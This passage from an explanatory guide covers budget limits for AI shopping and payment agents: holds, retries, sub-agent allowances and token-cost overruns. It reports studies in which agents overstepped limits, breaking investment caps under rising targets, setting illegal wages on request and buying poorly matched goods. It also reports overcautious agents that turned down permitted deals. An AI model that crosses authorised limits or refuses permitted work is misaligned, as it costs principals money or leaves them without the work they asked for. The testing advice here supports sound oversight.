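People often complain that strict checks keep interrupting the agent. *Beyond Denial* (2026) describes a way to reduce the interruptions without loosening the limits. In its setup, a program called Cedar approves or denies each action of an AI agent called OpenClaw. Originally, the agent learned about a rule only when Cedar denied an action. An added feature lets it ask beforehand what conditions a type of action must meet. A shopping agent that knew in advance that the $200 limit included tax and shipping could skip the $189 printer and look for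 one at $179 without being refused first. This doesn't help a principal who would have preferred the $189 printer.

That principal needs a limit that varies with the circumstances, such as $200 normally and $240 for delivery tomorrow. AP2 can't express "or" between the standard constraints in a mandate, because a payment must satisfy all of them. The principal could sign two sets of mandates, one with a $200 maximum and one with a $240 maximum that is valid only at shops with next-day delivery. They would then rely on AP2's rule that an agent may not present another open mandate until the verifier has rejected the last one. An agent that broke this rule might buy two printers.

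The IETF draft *Rego Policy in OAuth* (2026) goes further and proposes that the agent write a small program describing what it may do, which a server would then validate. The program would be in Rego, a language for access rules. The draft argues that broad permissions give an agent unchecked power, while narrow ones cause frequent failures that interrupt its work. Such a program could easily express the $240 exception, but the principal might struggle to review it. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 combinations, and a person glancing at a phone won't check them all. AP2's agents also draft their own limits, but one number is much easier to read than a program.

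Each condition about the outside world adds a data source that somebody has to trust. For example, a later version of the IETF draft on mandate constraints defines a new family of constraints on circumstances at the moment of payment, such as whether the paying account has money in it. If the data source is unavailable, the verifier can only refuse the payment or ask for approval. Anyone who audits the payment later also needs a record of what the source reported at the time.

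A conditional limit can still be checked deterministically. The price-and-total rule for the printer allows $214 for one mix of charges and rejects it for another, but two correct programs would always give the same answer. A condition is reasonable if the facts it depends on are already in a document that the shop has signed. It becomes risky when it depends on an outside feed, and no verifier should accept a condition that relies on an AI model's opinion.

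### Wishes that software can't check

Much of what a principal wants has no exact test. The best they can do is choose something checkable that comes close:

| The principal wants | Software could check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible connection time | A connection of 60 to 180 minutes | A quick change between neighbouring gates, or a slow one through passport control |
| Seats close to the main stage | Seats in listed blocks | A pillar in the way |
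| A printer that works with our laptops | A model on an approved list | New models |
| The cheapest offer | The lowest of three signed quotes | Every shop the agent didn't ask |
| Delivery by Friday | The shop's promised date | A late parcel |

The terms for connection time and seats are too vague to check. "The cheapest offer" and "delivery by Friday" are precise, but a verifier can't check them at payment either. It has data from only one checkout, so it can't compare prices at other shops, and if the payment goes through on Tuesday, it can't confirm that the order will arrive by Friday.

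AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 has constraints for the quantity and the amount, but none for closeness. The agent could list acceptable seats if the venue has published their identifiers, which is unlikely before tickets go on sale. Otherwise, AP2 lets the seller bring the user back to confirm.

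Vague words can also cost the principal money after a purchase. American Express published a framework for recording customers' instructions in October 2026, and it plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by AI agents' errors. But according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), cardholders may not be able to claim if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A cardholder who asks for "a really nice hotel under $300" may have a claim if the agent pays $400, but probably won't if the hotel is horrible.

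A vague wish is worth turning into numbers when the numbers come close to what the principal wants. A connection time limit of 60 to 180 minutes would wrongly block a 55-minute connection at a small airport where the principal knows every gate. A range of 40 to 240 minutes would allow it, along with some connections that most travellers would miss. The wider range makes more sense when a mistake is easy to undo. People who book a US flight directly with the airline at least a week ahead can generally cancel within 24 hours without a fee, so the agent can book the 55-minute connection and the principal can review it that evening.

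## Enforce the limit when payments overlap, fail or repeat

An agent can overspend even when the budget figure is right and the verifier's arithmetic is correct, because the verifier compares each payment with a balance that may be out of date by the time the payment goes through. This matters a lot to a company whose agents send payments seconds apart and sometimes send the same one twice, but hardly at all to someone whose agent buys one printer a year.

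### Two $300 payments from a $500 budget

Suppose a company gives its agents $500 for the week, and two of them each find something for $300 at the same moment. Software that checks the balance first and subtracts the payment afterwards could handle them like this:

| Step | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|
| Check payment A | $500 | $500, approved |
| Check payment B | $500 | $500, approved |
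| Pay A | $500 | $200 |
| Pay B | $200 | −$100 |

Each check was correct for the balance it read, but the company has spent $600. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on the order in which the steps happen to run.

The solution is to place a hold before paying. When the software approves payment A, it immediately moves $300 out of the available money, so only $200 is left when it checks payment B, and it refuses. The check and the hold have to be a single step, or the second check could still happen between them. *AESP* requires its budget software to process no other request between checking the limits and reserving the amount.

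Once the shop has collected the final total, say $280, the software records that amount as spent and releases the other $20 of the hold. If the shop definitely declined the sale, the software releases all $300 and the second agent can try again.

The hold has to cover the most that the shop can collect. Where a card network lets shops settle 15% above the authorised amount, a $300 purchase needs a $345 hold. Whoever enforces the limit also has to see every payment. A card issuer places holds only on its own card, so two agents with $500 cards from different issuers can spend $1,000 without either issuer noticing a problem.

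### A payment whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the software sends payment A, gets no reply, and stops waiting after a minute, which programmers call a timeout. The payment company may never have received the request, or it may have paid the shop and sent a reply that got lost.

It is tempting to treat the timeout as a failure and release the $300. If the company then makes payment B and A turns out to have gone through, the company has spent $600 again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that waiting longer doesn't settle the matter, because a request that never arrived and a reply that is very late look the same to the sender. Their rule is to keep the hold until there is proof either way:

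| Event | Available | On hold | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Software approves A and places a hold | $200 | $300 | $0 |
| A times out | $200 | $300 | $0 |
| Second agent asks to pay $300 for B | $200, refused | $300 | $0 |
| Either: the payment company confirms A | $200 | $0 | $300 |
| Or: it proves that A can't go through | $500 | $0 | $0 |

Every row adds up to $500. For the last row, the payment company has to report that it has no record of A and also block the request for A from being accepted later, since that request could still be on its way.

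If no proof ever comes, the software can keep the hold or write off the $300. Writing it off permanently removes that amount from the budget, even if the payment never happened.

The agent may also retry the payment. This is safe if the retry carries the same reference number as the original (an *idempotency key*) and the payment company answers a repeated number with the first result instead of paying again. Every attempt at the same purchase therefore needs the same number. An AI agent that goes back to the shop and fills in the checkout again will probably create a new order with a new number, which the payment company will treat as a separate purchase.

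### What the work on crashes proves

Software can also crash halfway through a payment. If it sends the payment before recording the hold, a crash in between leaves a payment that no hold covers. Zhu and Wang therefore have the software record the payment as uncertain before sending it. A crash then leaves, at worst, a hold for a payment that never went out, which is inconvenient but can't cause overspending.

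They prove that under their rules the available, held, spent and written-off money always adds up to the original budget, whatever order the crashes, retries and late replies come in. They also prove that actual charges plus the highest possible cost of every uncertain payment never exceed the budget. The second result depends on several assumptions:

- Every payment goes through a gateway that the agent can't get around.
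- The gateway treats a repeated reference number as one payment.
- Nobody can charge more than the maximum agreed for a payment.
- Receipts are truthful and state the full charge.

Ordinary card payments violate the third assumption unless the hold includes the network's allowance. A force push violates the first because it settles without authorisation. Zhu and Wang say that some money may stay on hold forever if a seller issues receipts but can't recognise repeated requests. If the agent's own report is the only record of spending, their method keeps the internal books consistent but can't guarantee what the agent actually spent.

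They also tested the rules by exploring every state that a small model with two agents and two units of budget could reach, and found no violation in 16,592 states. They then built a prototype, killed its processes nine times at awkward moments, and found no overspending in ten test scenarios. When they changed the rules so that a timeout released the hold, their checks caught the resulting overspending. The prototype didn't move budgets between separate databases, so only the proof and the small models support that part.

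### Divide the budget among sub-agents

An agent with a large job often starts other agents, called *sub-agents*, to do parts of it. If the main agent has $500 and tells three sub-agents that they may each spend up to $500, together they could spend $1,500 of the company's money. The main agent should instead subtract each allowance from its own. If it gives out $200, $150 and $100, it has $50 left, and whatever a sub-agent doesn't spend goes back to it.

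*AESP* does this for every sub-agent and also deducts each sub-agent's payments from the parent's budget, so the agents together can't spend more than the first one was allowed. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library for building agents that also deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $150. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version, but a principal should test for this kind of mistake because payments that follow the rules will never reveal it.

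Some credentials set a spending limit but don't track what has been spent. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a signed digital credential that agents pass down a chain. Each agent can lower the limit but never raise it. A company could give its agent a $5 credential, and the agent could give a researcher a version limited to $1. But it could give the same $1 version to ten researchers, and all ten would be valid. The limit applies to each credential separately, and the service that checks it doesn't add up what the others have spent. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. Any credential of this type needs a party that tracks total spending, as AP2's budget constraint does.

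Agents that share a budget must communicate to track the total spent, and communication sometimes fails. Suppose $300 of the budget is left, and two agents that can't reach each other or the record-keeper each want to spend it. If both must decide immediately, both will approve their payments, because neither can tell whether the other is spending. Zhu and Wang use this argument to prove that when communication can fail, no system can guarantee both immediate approval and a total within the limit.

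The principal can therefore either have agents wait when they lose contact or divide the money beforehand. If two agents get $250 each, though, neither can make a $300 purchase that a pooled $500 limit would allow.

### Charges that nobody knows until afterwards

In the examples so far, the price was known before the payment. When an agent pays for its own use of an AI model, the charge depends on how much text the model reads and writes, so the exact cost is known only after the model answers. Most published evidence on overrun budgets concerns charges like these.

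*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which users of software for building AI agents reported unplanned spending between 2023 and 2026. Khan found them by searching the GitHub fault reports of 21 established projects for words like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project either offered a spending limit or had a complaint about runaway costs. The full catalogue has 110 entries. The other 47 are mostly developers' admissions that their project lacked a working limit, or requests for one.

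The largest loss was about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days. Developers often fixed the fault within a day or two of a report, but by then somebody had already paid. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in unrelated projects, but not how common they are.

Across all 110 entries, Khan sorted the causes like this:

| Cause | Entries |
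|---|---|
| The agent kept retrying something that failed | 27 |
| The cost was missing from the records or hard to see | 22 |
| Prompts kept growing as the agent worked | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied the cost | 13 |
| The software had no proper budget control | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spent at once | 11 |
| The software ignored a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media inflated the cost | 6 |

The counts are rough. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the first on causes (a score of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but much more on the type of report (0.84).

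Retry loops matter most here because a limit on each call doesn't stop them, just as Knight Capital's price limit didn't restrict the number of its orders. A limit on total spending would stop them, but only if the software checks it before each call. Khan gave an agent a two-cent budget and a task that made it keep retrying, then ran it under five existing controls. Three counted the agent's steps instead of its money, and the other two added up the cost after each call. The agent went over budget under all five controls in all 30 runs. It never went over budget under Khan's software, which reserved the estimated cost before each call.

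### What the proposed fix did in tests

Khan's fix is a budget written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that copies the budget or uses the same part of it twice. To find out what this adds, Khan had three sub-agents each make one call to an AI model at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the software's estimate beforehand was 31:

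| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, checked before the call and updated after it | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One balance, with the check and the hold in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Khan's fix, with the budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Khan's fix, with the budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first version went over budget in all 30 trials and the others never did, so an ordinary shared balance with a proper hold kept to the limit as well as the new method did. The trials were almost identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so all 30 provide little more evidence than one would. The advantage of the new method is that a programmer can't forget the hold, since the faulty version won't run. Khan says so, and also finds that with a single agent, four lines of ordinary code work just as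 well.

Both methods refused calls that the budget could have paid for. With the shared balance, the first call left 37 units and a second call needed 31, so a sub-agent that waited and asked again would have got through. With the split budget, each sub-agent had only 20 units, too few for a call, so all 60 went unused. When sub-agents can reach a common record, a shared balance with holds wastes less of a tight budget than a split does.

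The estimates also have to be high enough to cover the real cost, but Khan's default method held four to six times that amount. In a trial with a five-cent budget, it allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending 4.04 cents. By the trial's figures, the remaining 0.96 cents would have covered about five more tasks, but each needed a hold of slightly more than a cent. Asking the AI provider to count the text beforehand brings the hold close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. Providers also charge for hidden reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, so the principal still needs the provider's own limit on reasoning.

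A hold also doesn't help if the provider underreports the final charge. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138% of the budget. Comparing the records with the real bill after every third call cut the average overrun to 23%. A principal who relies on reported usage should check it against invoices, and more often when the budget is small.

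### When the hold itself refuses a good purchase

In the $500 example, the second agent couldn't make its $300 purchase while it was unclear whether the first payment had gone through. If it hadn't, the refusal was wrong, and such a refusal may last a while. Hotels can take up to a month to collect on a card, so one booking can tie up part of a monthly budget for the whole month.

The principal can work out whether releasing an uncertain hold early is worth the risk. Suppose one in fifty payments still unconfirmed after ten days turns out to have gone through. If the company releases the $300 and makes the second purchase, it has a 2% chance of going $100 over budget, an expected overrun of $2. If the second purchase is worth $40 more than it costs, refusing it loses $40. A company that only wants to keep its spending near $500 should release the hold, but one with exactly $500 in its account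 should not.

Early releases are riskier when many payments are uncertain at once. If a fault at the payment company loses its replies, dozens of payments may time out in the same hour, and most of them may have gone through. A principal who allows early releases should therefore cap the total amount released at any one time, because the budget can't run over by more than that amount.

### A budget that runs out halfway

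Even when a limit holds, money can be wasted if the agent reaches it in the middle of a job. Suppose a company gives an agent $500 to arrange a stall at a trade fair. The agent pays a non-refundable $260 for the table and $150 for a banner, then finds that delivering the banner costs $110. Only $90 is left, so the software refuses the payment. The company has spent $410, and the banner is still at the print shop.

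If the agent had collected all three prices first, it would have seen that the job cost $520. It could then have chosen a cheaper banner or stopped before spending anything.

Often the last price isn't known at the start. The courier might charge anywhere from $70 to $110, depending on the banner's weight. The principal can set aside a *completion reserve*, money that the agent can spend only on finishing the job. With $110 in reserve, the agent has $390 for the table and banner. After buying the table it has $130 left, so it buys a $130 banner instead of the $150 one. If the courier then charges $80, the whole job costs $470.

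In that case the reserve wrongly blocked the better banner, which would have brought the total to only $490. The principal has to weigh such refusals against the risk of being left with a table and no banner. A large reserve makes sense when the early payments are non-refundable and useless without the last step. It makes less sense for separate purchases, like a month's office supplies, where running out of money before the last item doesn't make the others useless.

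The software has to enforce the reserve, or the agent may spend it on the better banner. One way to do this with existing tools is to give the agent two mandates, one for $390 and another for $110 that is valid only at courier companies.

A reserve for the last step gives the agent a reason to check that the job fits the budget before it begins, because the reserved money comes out of what it can spend on the first step. An agent that can count on going slightly over the limit at the end has less reason to check. A principal might still have a good reason to allow the overrun. A $520 stall may not be worth buying at the start, but once the company has spent $410 that it can't get back, another $110 buys a finished stall, so refusing the last payment would be a mistake.

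When the agent is paying for its own work, the reserve can cover the cost of stopping cleanly. The Concordat library limits an AI model's next answer to what the budget has left, so the final answer can end in mid-sentence. It marks the run as out of budget and leaves the conversation in a state that a person can resume. By contrast, an entry in Khan's catalogue describes an OpenAI toolkit for building agents that caps the number of turns an agent may take. When asked how an agent could finish gracefully at that cap, a developer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." With a $20 budget for a programming task, a principal could have the agent stop new work at $18 and use the last $2 to save its files and list what remains to be done.

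## Tell the agent its limits and test whether it keeps them

Software can block a payment that goes over the limit, but by then the agent has already picked the printer. If the agent misunderstood the limit, it may come back with nothing, or with a cheaper printer that passes every check but isn't what the principal wants. So the principal has to word the limit carefully and test how a particular AI model acts on that wording before trusting the model with money.

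### How agents read "around $200"

In *ComboShoppingBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, compared three ways of stating a budget. They gave 11 AI models 291 shopping tasks in a simulated shop, such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. Each model did every task with its reasoning mode on and again with it off, for a total of 22 configurations.

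For each task, an AI model first put together a suitable basket, and software worked out the lowest final total for it after coupons and delivery. The researchers then drew a window of at least 15% on either side of that total and rounded it outwards. A basket that costs 298.14 yuan, for example, gives a window of 250 to 350 yuan. The request stated this budget in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned in effect at random:

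| Wording in the example | Final totals that met the request | Baskets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 85% |
| Between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 87% |
| Around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 49% |

In 36% of the "around" tasks the basket cost less than the bottom of the window, so at most 15% cost more than the top. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often take "around" as an upper limit. When the request gave both ends of a window of the same width, agents usually landed inside it, which supports this conclusion. But nobody asked the agents for their reasons, and every request also told them to make the best use of their coupons, which is a hint to save money.

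The 15% comes from a survey that asked 35 people which final totals they would still call "about" a given amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above. For "around $200", that gives a range of $166 to $226, so most people who use the phrase would probably accept the $210.12 printer, but an agent that treats $200 as a cap would refuse it.

Whether underspending is a mistake depends on the purchase. Li and colleagues count it as one because a much cheaper basket may be of lower quality or leave something out. That makes sense for a dinner for five, but not for someone who gets a perfectly good printer for $150. A principal can easily avoid the ambiguity by stating both the expected total and the maximum: "I expect to pay about $200 in total, and up to $220 is fine."

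Agents also got totals wrong because they didn't do the sums. GPT-5.5 met 86% of all budgets with reasoning on and 62% with it off. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, did worse with reasoning on (63%, against 75% with it off), and its calculator use fell from about four calls per task to about one. An instruction to work out the final total with a calculator before buying is probably worth adding.

### Whether agents keep a limit they understand

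Agents mostly keep a price limit when it is one clear number and they can meet their goal without breaking it. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models haggle over a price in 1,800 negotiations each, against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. The agent was sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller. It had a private limit that it must not cross, which for a buyer is the most it may pay.

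The researchers counted the negotiations in which the agent crossed its limit, named a price outside the permitted range or made an invalid move. Seven models never did any of these: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The share of negotiations with at least one of these errors was 0.06% for Gemma 4 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, 0.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.3% for GLM-5.1, 1.5% for Grok 4.20 and 2.1% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Because these figures combine all three errors, the rate of limit breaches alone can't be higher.

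GPT-4o-mini's perfect record is less impressive because it reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible, against 99% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that walks away from about half the possible deals will rarely overspend, and a test that counts only overspending would give both models the same score.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports similar rates. When a deal was possible, every model broke its limit less than 1% of the time. When no deal could suit both sides, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of cases, but sellers did in up to 2.3%.

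Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested sixteen models on purchases. They described a shopper, a suitable product and a price ceiling for automatic purchases, then varied only the product's price. With neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought 91% to 99% of the time at every tested price from 12% to 90% of the ceiling. At 120% of the ceiling they bought 0.4% of the time, and the models that had always bought below the ceiling did not buy at all.

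That is a very sharp response, but the description had a labelled line comparing the price with the limit, so the agents had no tax to add. For a $200 limit, the main price test also goes from $180 to $240, which skips nearly every case a tolerance is meant to cover.

Agents were much worse at holding back for reasons that weren't numerical. When the description warned that the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still bought it in 89% of cases. They treated a price under the ceiling as permission to buy, which many people do not. When fifteen people played the shopper, they withheld permission to buy without asking in 37 of 63 answers, even though the product was suitable, returnable and fairly priced.

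Written rules reduced unauthorized purchases. Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's answers into a short list of conditions, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the agent's instructions. Without the list, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where that person would not have allowed it. With the list, they did so in 11% to 48%. However, the share of permitted purchases that agents failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The researchers tested each list on the same cases they had built it from, so the result shows how well models follow rules but is weak evidence of how well the rules would fit new purchases.

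### When the goal can't be reached within the limit

The worst results come from an experiment in which a limit conflicts with a target. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, put eight models in simulated economic jobs. In one job, the agent ran an investment fund that could put only a certain share of its money, such as 20%, into a single risky asset. The researchers kept the decision and the limit the same but varied the source of the pressure. In the first setting, the agent had a return target. In the second, the user asked it to break the limit. In the third, the user's request was legitimate, but someone else in the simulation, such as a manager or client, pressed for a breach.

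These are the shares of trades that broke the limit, leaving out runs in which the agent didn't trade:

| Model | Return target only | User asks for a breach | Someone else presses for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
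| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 0% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 mini never broke the limit when a person asked it to, but nearly always did when left alone with a target. A likely reason is that a request to break a rule draws the model's attention to the rule, while a target doesn't. Someone who tested the agent only by trying to talk it into overspending would have missed this failure.

The same models don't reliably refuse direct requests to break the law either. When they set wages and the user asked for pay below the legal minimum, they complied in 44% to 100% of cases. When the user gave only a cost target, they set pay below the minimum in 0% to 25% of cases.

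In a longer version, the agent ran the fund for 30 periods and remembered the earlier ones, and the target rose every ten periods. No model ever broke the limit when the target stayed fixed. With the rising target, every model kept the limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and on average 87.5% of trades in the next ten periods broke the limit. GPT-5.4, which had seemed careful in single decisions, broke it every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke it least often, in 20% of trades in those ten periods and 45% in the last ten.

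An agent that buys printers may behave better than one that manages a fund, because a shopping list puts less pressure on it than a performance target. But it is easy to create similar pressure by accident. If someone asks for a colour laser printer that also scans, works with an old laptop and costs at most $200, and insists that the agent finish the job, there may be no such printer. The instructions should therefore cover that case. The buyer's prompt in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI agents that bargain with each other, repeats three times that the agent must not exceed its budget. It also gives the agent the option of rejecting the offer and saying it can't afford it. That option probably matters more than the repetition, because it makes buying nothing an acceptable result.

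### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments have successors. The last column lists models that Chen and colleagues tested in November 2026:

| Developer | Examples from the experiments above | Tested in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
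| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, V4 Pro | V4 Pro |

The newer models do well with plain budgets. Of the 80 payment tasks, 27 were mainly about buying data within a tight budget. Seven of the 12 models passed all 27, including every Claude model, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Luna passed 20.

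A model that keeps to a budget can still lose money in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that paid twice for a filing sheet, passed every budget task but accepted all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine. Each model did each task only once, and no target rose halfway through. There is decent evidence that the best current models can keep to a stated budget, but none here about what they do when the budget makes the job impossible.

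### Whether to tell the agent its budget

If software enforces the cap, the principal could choose not to tell the agent about it. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using agents that repair faulty computer programs. The budget limited tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI providers charge. The main cap of 1,532 tokens was enough for about two attempts.

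The researchers changed two things separately, whether software enforced the cap and what the prompt said. One version of the prompt had a dull sentence about as long as the budget sentence, saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. This worked like a placebo in a drug trial, because any added sentence might change what a model does. They ran 136 tasks four times under each condition, with an open model called Qwen3-Coder-30B:

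| Extra sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| The budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| The dull sentence | Yes | 60.7% |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, but it also cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Agents told about the cap succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents told nothing. However, their success rate was 2.8 points lower than that of agents given a dull control sentence instead, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher.

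The researchers had predicted that announcing the budget would do no harm and would reduce waste. At a tighter cap, the announcement scored 4.2 points lower than the dull comparison sentence. A running count of the remaining budget didn't help (58.0%, against 58.7% for a similar but meaningless line), nor did advice to plan the work or a warning that exceeding the budget would end the attempt.

The result may not transfer to shopping. An AI model can't easily count its own tokens, so it has little use for a token limit, but it can read the price of a printer. An agent that learned about a $200 cap only from refusals would waste time on printers that cost too much, and the refusals would eventually reveal the cap anyway. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the dull sentence mentioned an evaluation, which might have had its own effect.

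Telling the agent about a limit does not replace enforcing it, and that lesson does transfer. Before crediting a budget prompt with an improvement, developers should also compare it with an uninformative sentence of the same length.

For purchases, the principal can also tell the agent a lower limit than the one the software enforces. If the agent is told "$200 in total" and the software's cap is $220, it searches around the right figure, and a small arithmetic error doesn't block the purchase. The agent also can't reveal the $220 to a seller, because it doesn't know it. But it will turn down the $210.12 printer, so this suits a principal who sees the extra $20 as room for mistakes and not as money they would gladly spend.

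### Whether a limit becomes a target

Jeffrey Larson and Ryan Hamilton reported in 2012 that shoppers who set themselves a price limit can end up preferring more expensive goods. They propose that these shoppers first check the price against the limit and, once it passes, judge the product mostly on quality, while shoppers without a limit keep weighing the price throughout.

Shimizu and colleagues' results look much like this. Price made almost no difference to whether the agents bought when it was between 12% and 90% of the ceiling. Only the most cautious instructions changed that. Under one of them, agents bought 72% of the time at the lowest price and 49% at the highest. But each trial offered only one product, so the agents never had a cheaper one to pass over.

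*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) comes closer, because its agents chose how much to spend on research before answering a question. On 72 questions where cheap sources were enough, this is what they spent on average, in the benchmark's own units:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more on questions that didn't need it when they had larger budgets. Gemini bought the expensive "deep research" option on 1.4% of questions with the smaller budgets and 19.4% with the largest. Sonnet and Gemini also exceeded the smallest budget on average, so it didn't limit them much.

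Spending grew much more slowly than the budget, though, and no model's average came near 480. GPT-5.4 underspent on a different set of questions, which did need the expensive research. It bought the research in 3 of the 115 cases where the budget comfortably covered it.

Together with the baskets that fell short of "around 300 yuan", this gives mixed evidence, and none of these experiments is a proper equivalent of Larson and Hamilton's. A proper equivalent would give an agent the same request and the same shops every time and change only the limit. Suppose a $150 printer does everything the principal asked for. If the agent buys it under a $200 limit but buys a $280 printer under a $300 limit, the limit is affecting its choice.

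Until someone runs that test on the model in question, it is safer to state the aim and the limit separately. An agent told to "buy the cheapest printer that prints in colour and works with our laptops, and never pay more than $200 in total" has a reason to spend only $150 if that is enough, unlike an agent told "You have $200 for a printer."

### What developers tell their models about scope

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In 2025 OpenAI added a section on agents that work alone for long stretches to its document, the *Model Spec*. It calls for the agent to act only within a scope agreed with the user. The scope should cover which smaller goals the agent may pursue and which side effects are acceptable, such as spending the user's money. The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions, so if a company writes a $200 limit into its purchasing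 agent's settings and an employee tells the agent to go up to $250, the company's limit should apply.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules. The constitution has a short list of things Claude models must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, but going over a budget isn't on it. It does include staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do among the standards of a conscientious professional. It also says that firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A spending limit often meets the last condition, since a seller gains by persuading an agent to spend more.

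Neither document specifies what "$200" includes. An agent that followed either one faithfully and found the $210.12 printer should ask the principal, or not buy the printer if it can't ask, unless the principal had allowed some tolerance. Both documents describe the behavior the developer is aiming for, which a model's actual behavior may not match. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini come from the same company, yet they behaved very differently when they had a return target.

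### A short test

A principal can test an agent in a practice shop with pretend payments. Software should record every payment the agent tries to make, including those a cap would block, to show what the agent does on its own.

1. **Write the limit in several ways.** For the printer, these could be "up to $200", "up to $200 including tax and shipping", "around $200", and "about $200, and never more than $220 in total". Reword each one two or three times without changing its meaning, and add a version with an irrelevant sentence. Any difference between wordings that is no bigger than the difference the irrelevant sentence makes isn't worth acting on.
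2. **Put offers a few cents either side of the limit.** With 8% tax and $6 shipping, these three do the job for a $200 limit on the final total:

| Price on the page | Final total | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| $179.58 | $199.95 | Buy |
| $179.63 | $200.00 | Buy |
| $179.68 | $200.05 | Don't buy |

Prices of $198.10, $198.15 and $198.19 do the same for $220. All six items are listed at under $200 on the product page, so an agent that forgets the tax will buy every one.

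3. **Add some harder cases.** In one, no suitable printer costs less than the limit and the request says the job is urgent. In another, a $150 printer meets every requirement, and the limit is $200 in some runs and $300 in others.
4. **Repeat each case.** If an agent never overspends in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. After 60 clean runs the figure is about 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Twenty runs are enough to catch a model like GPT-5.4 mini with a return target, and far too few to tell a 1% rate from zero.
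5. **Record the rates separately.** The useful ones are the share of over-limit offers that the agent tried to buy, the share of good offers within the limit that it turned down, how often it stopped to ask, and the average amount it spent when $150 was enough. A single pass rate would hide an overcautious agent like GPT-4o-mini.

The principal should repeat the test whenever the model changes, even to a smaller version of the same one.

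The two kinds of mistake shouldn't get equal weight when choosing between wordings. For a simple cap on the final total, a wording that causes a few attempts to pay $200.05 does little harm, because software outside the agent will catch them, but that software can't detect a good printer that the agent never tried to buy. Violations matter more when a condition exists only in the agent's instructions, such as allowing the extra $20 for tax and shipping alone. With no outside check, a 2% failure rate means that about one in fifty of the tempting offers will get through.

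## Keep sellers from charging up to the limit

An agent can stay within its limit and still pay too much, because a seller who knows the limit can raise the price to match it. The shop may then take the extra $20 that a principal allows for tax and shipping.

### What the printer costs when the shop can see the limit

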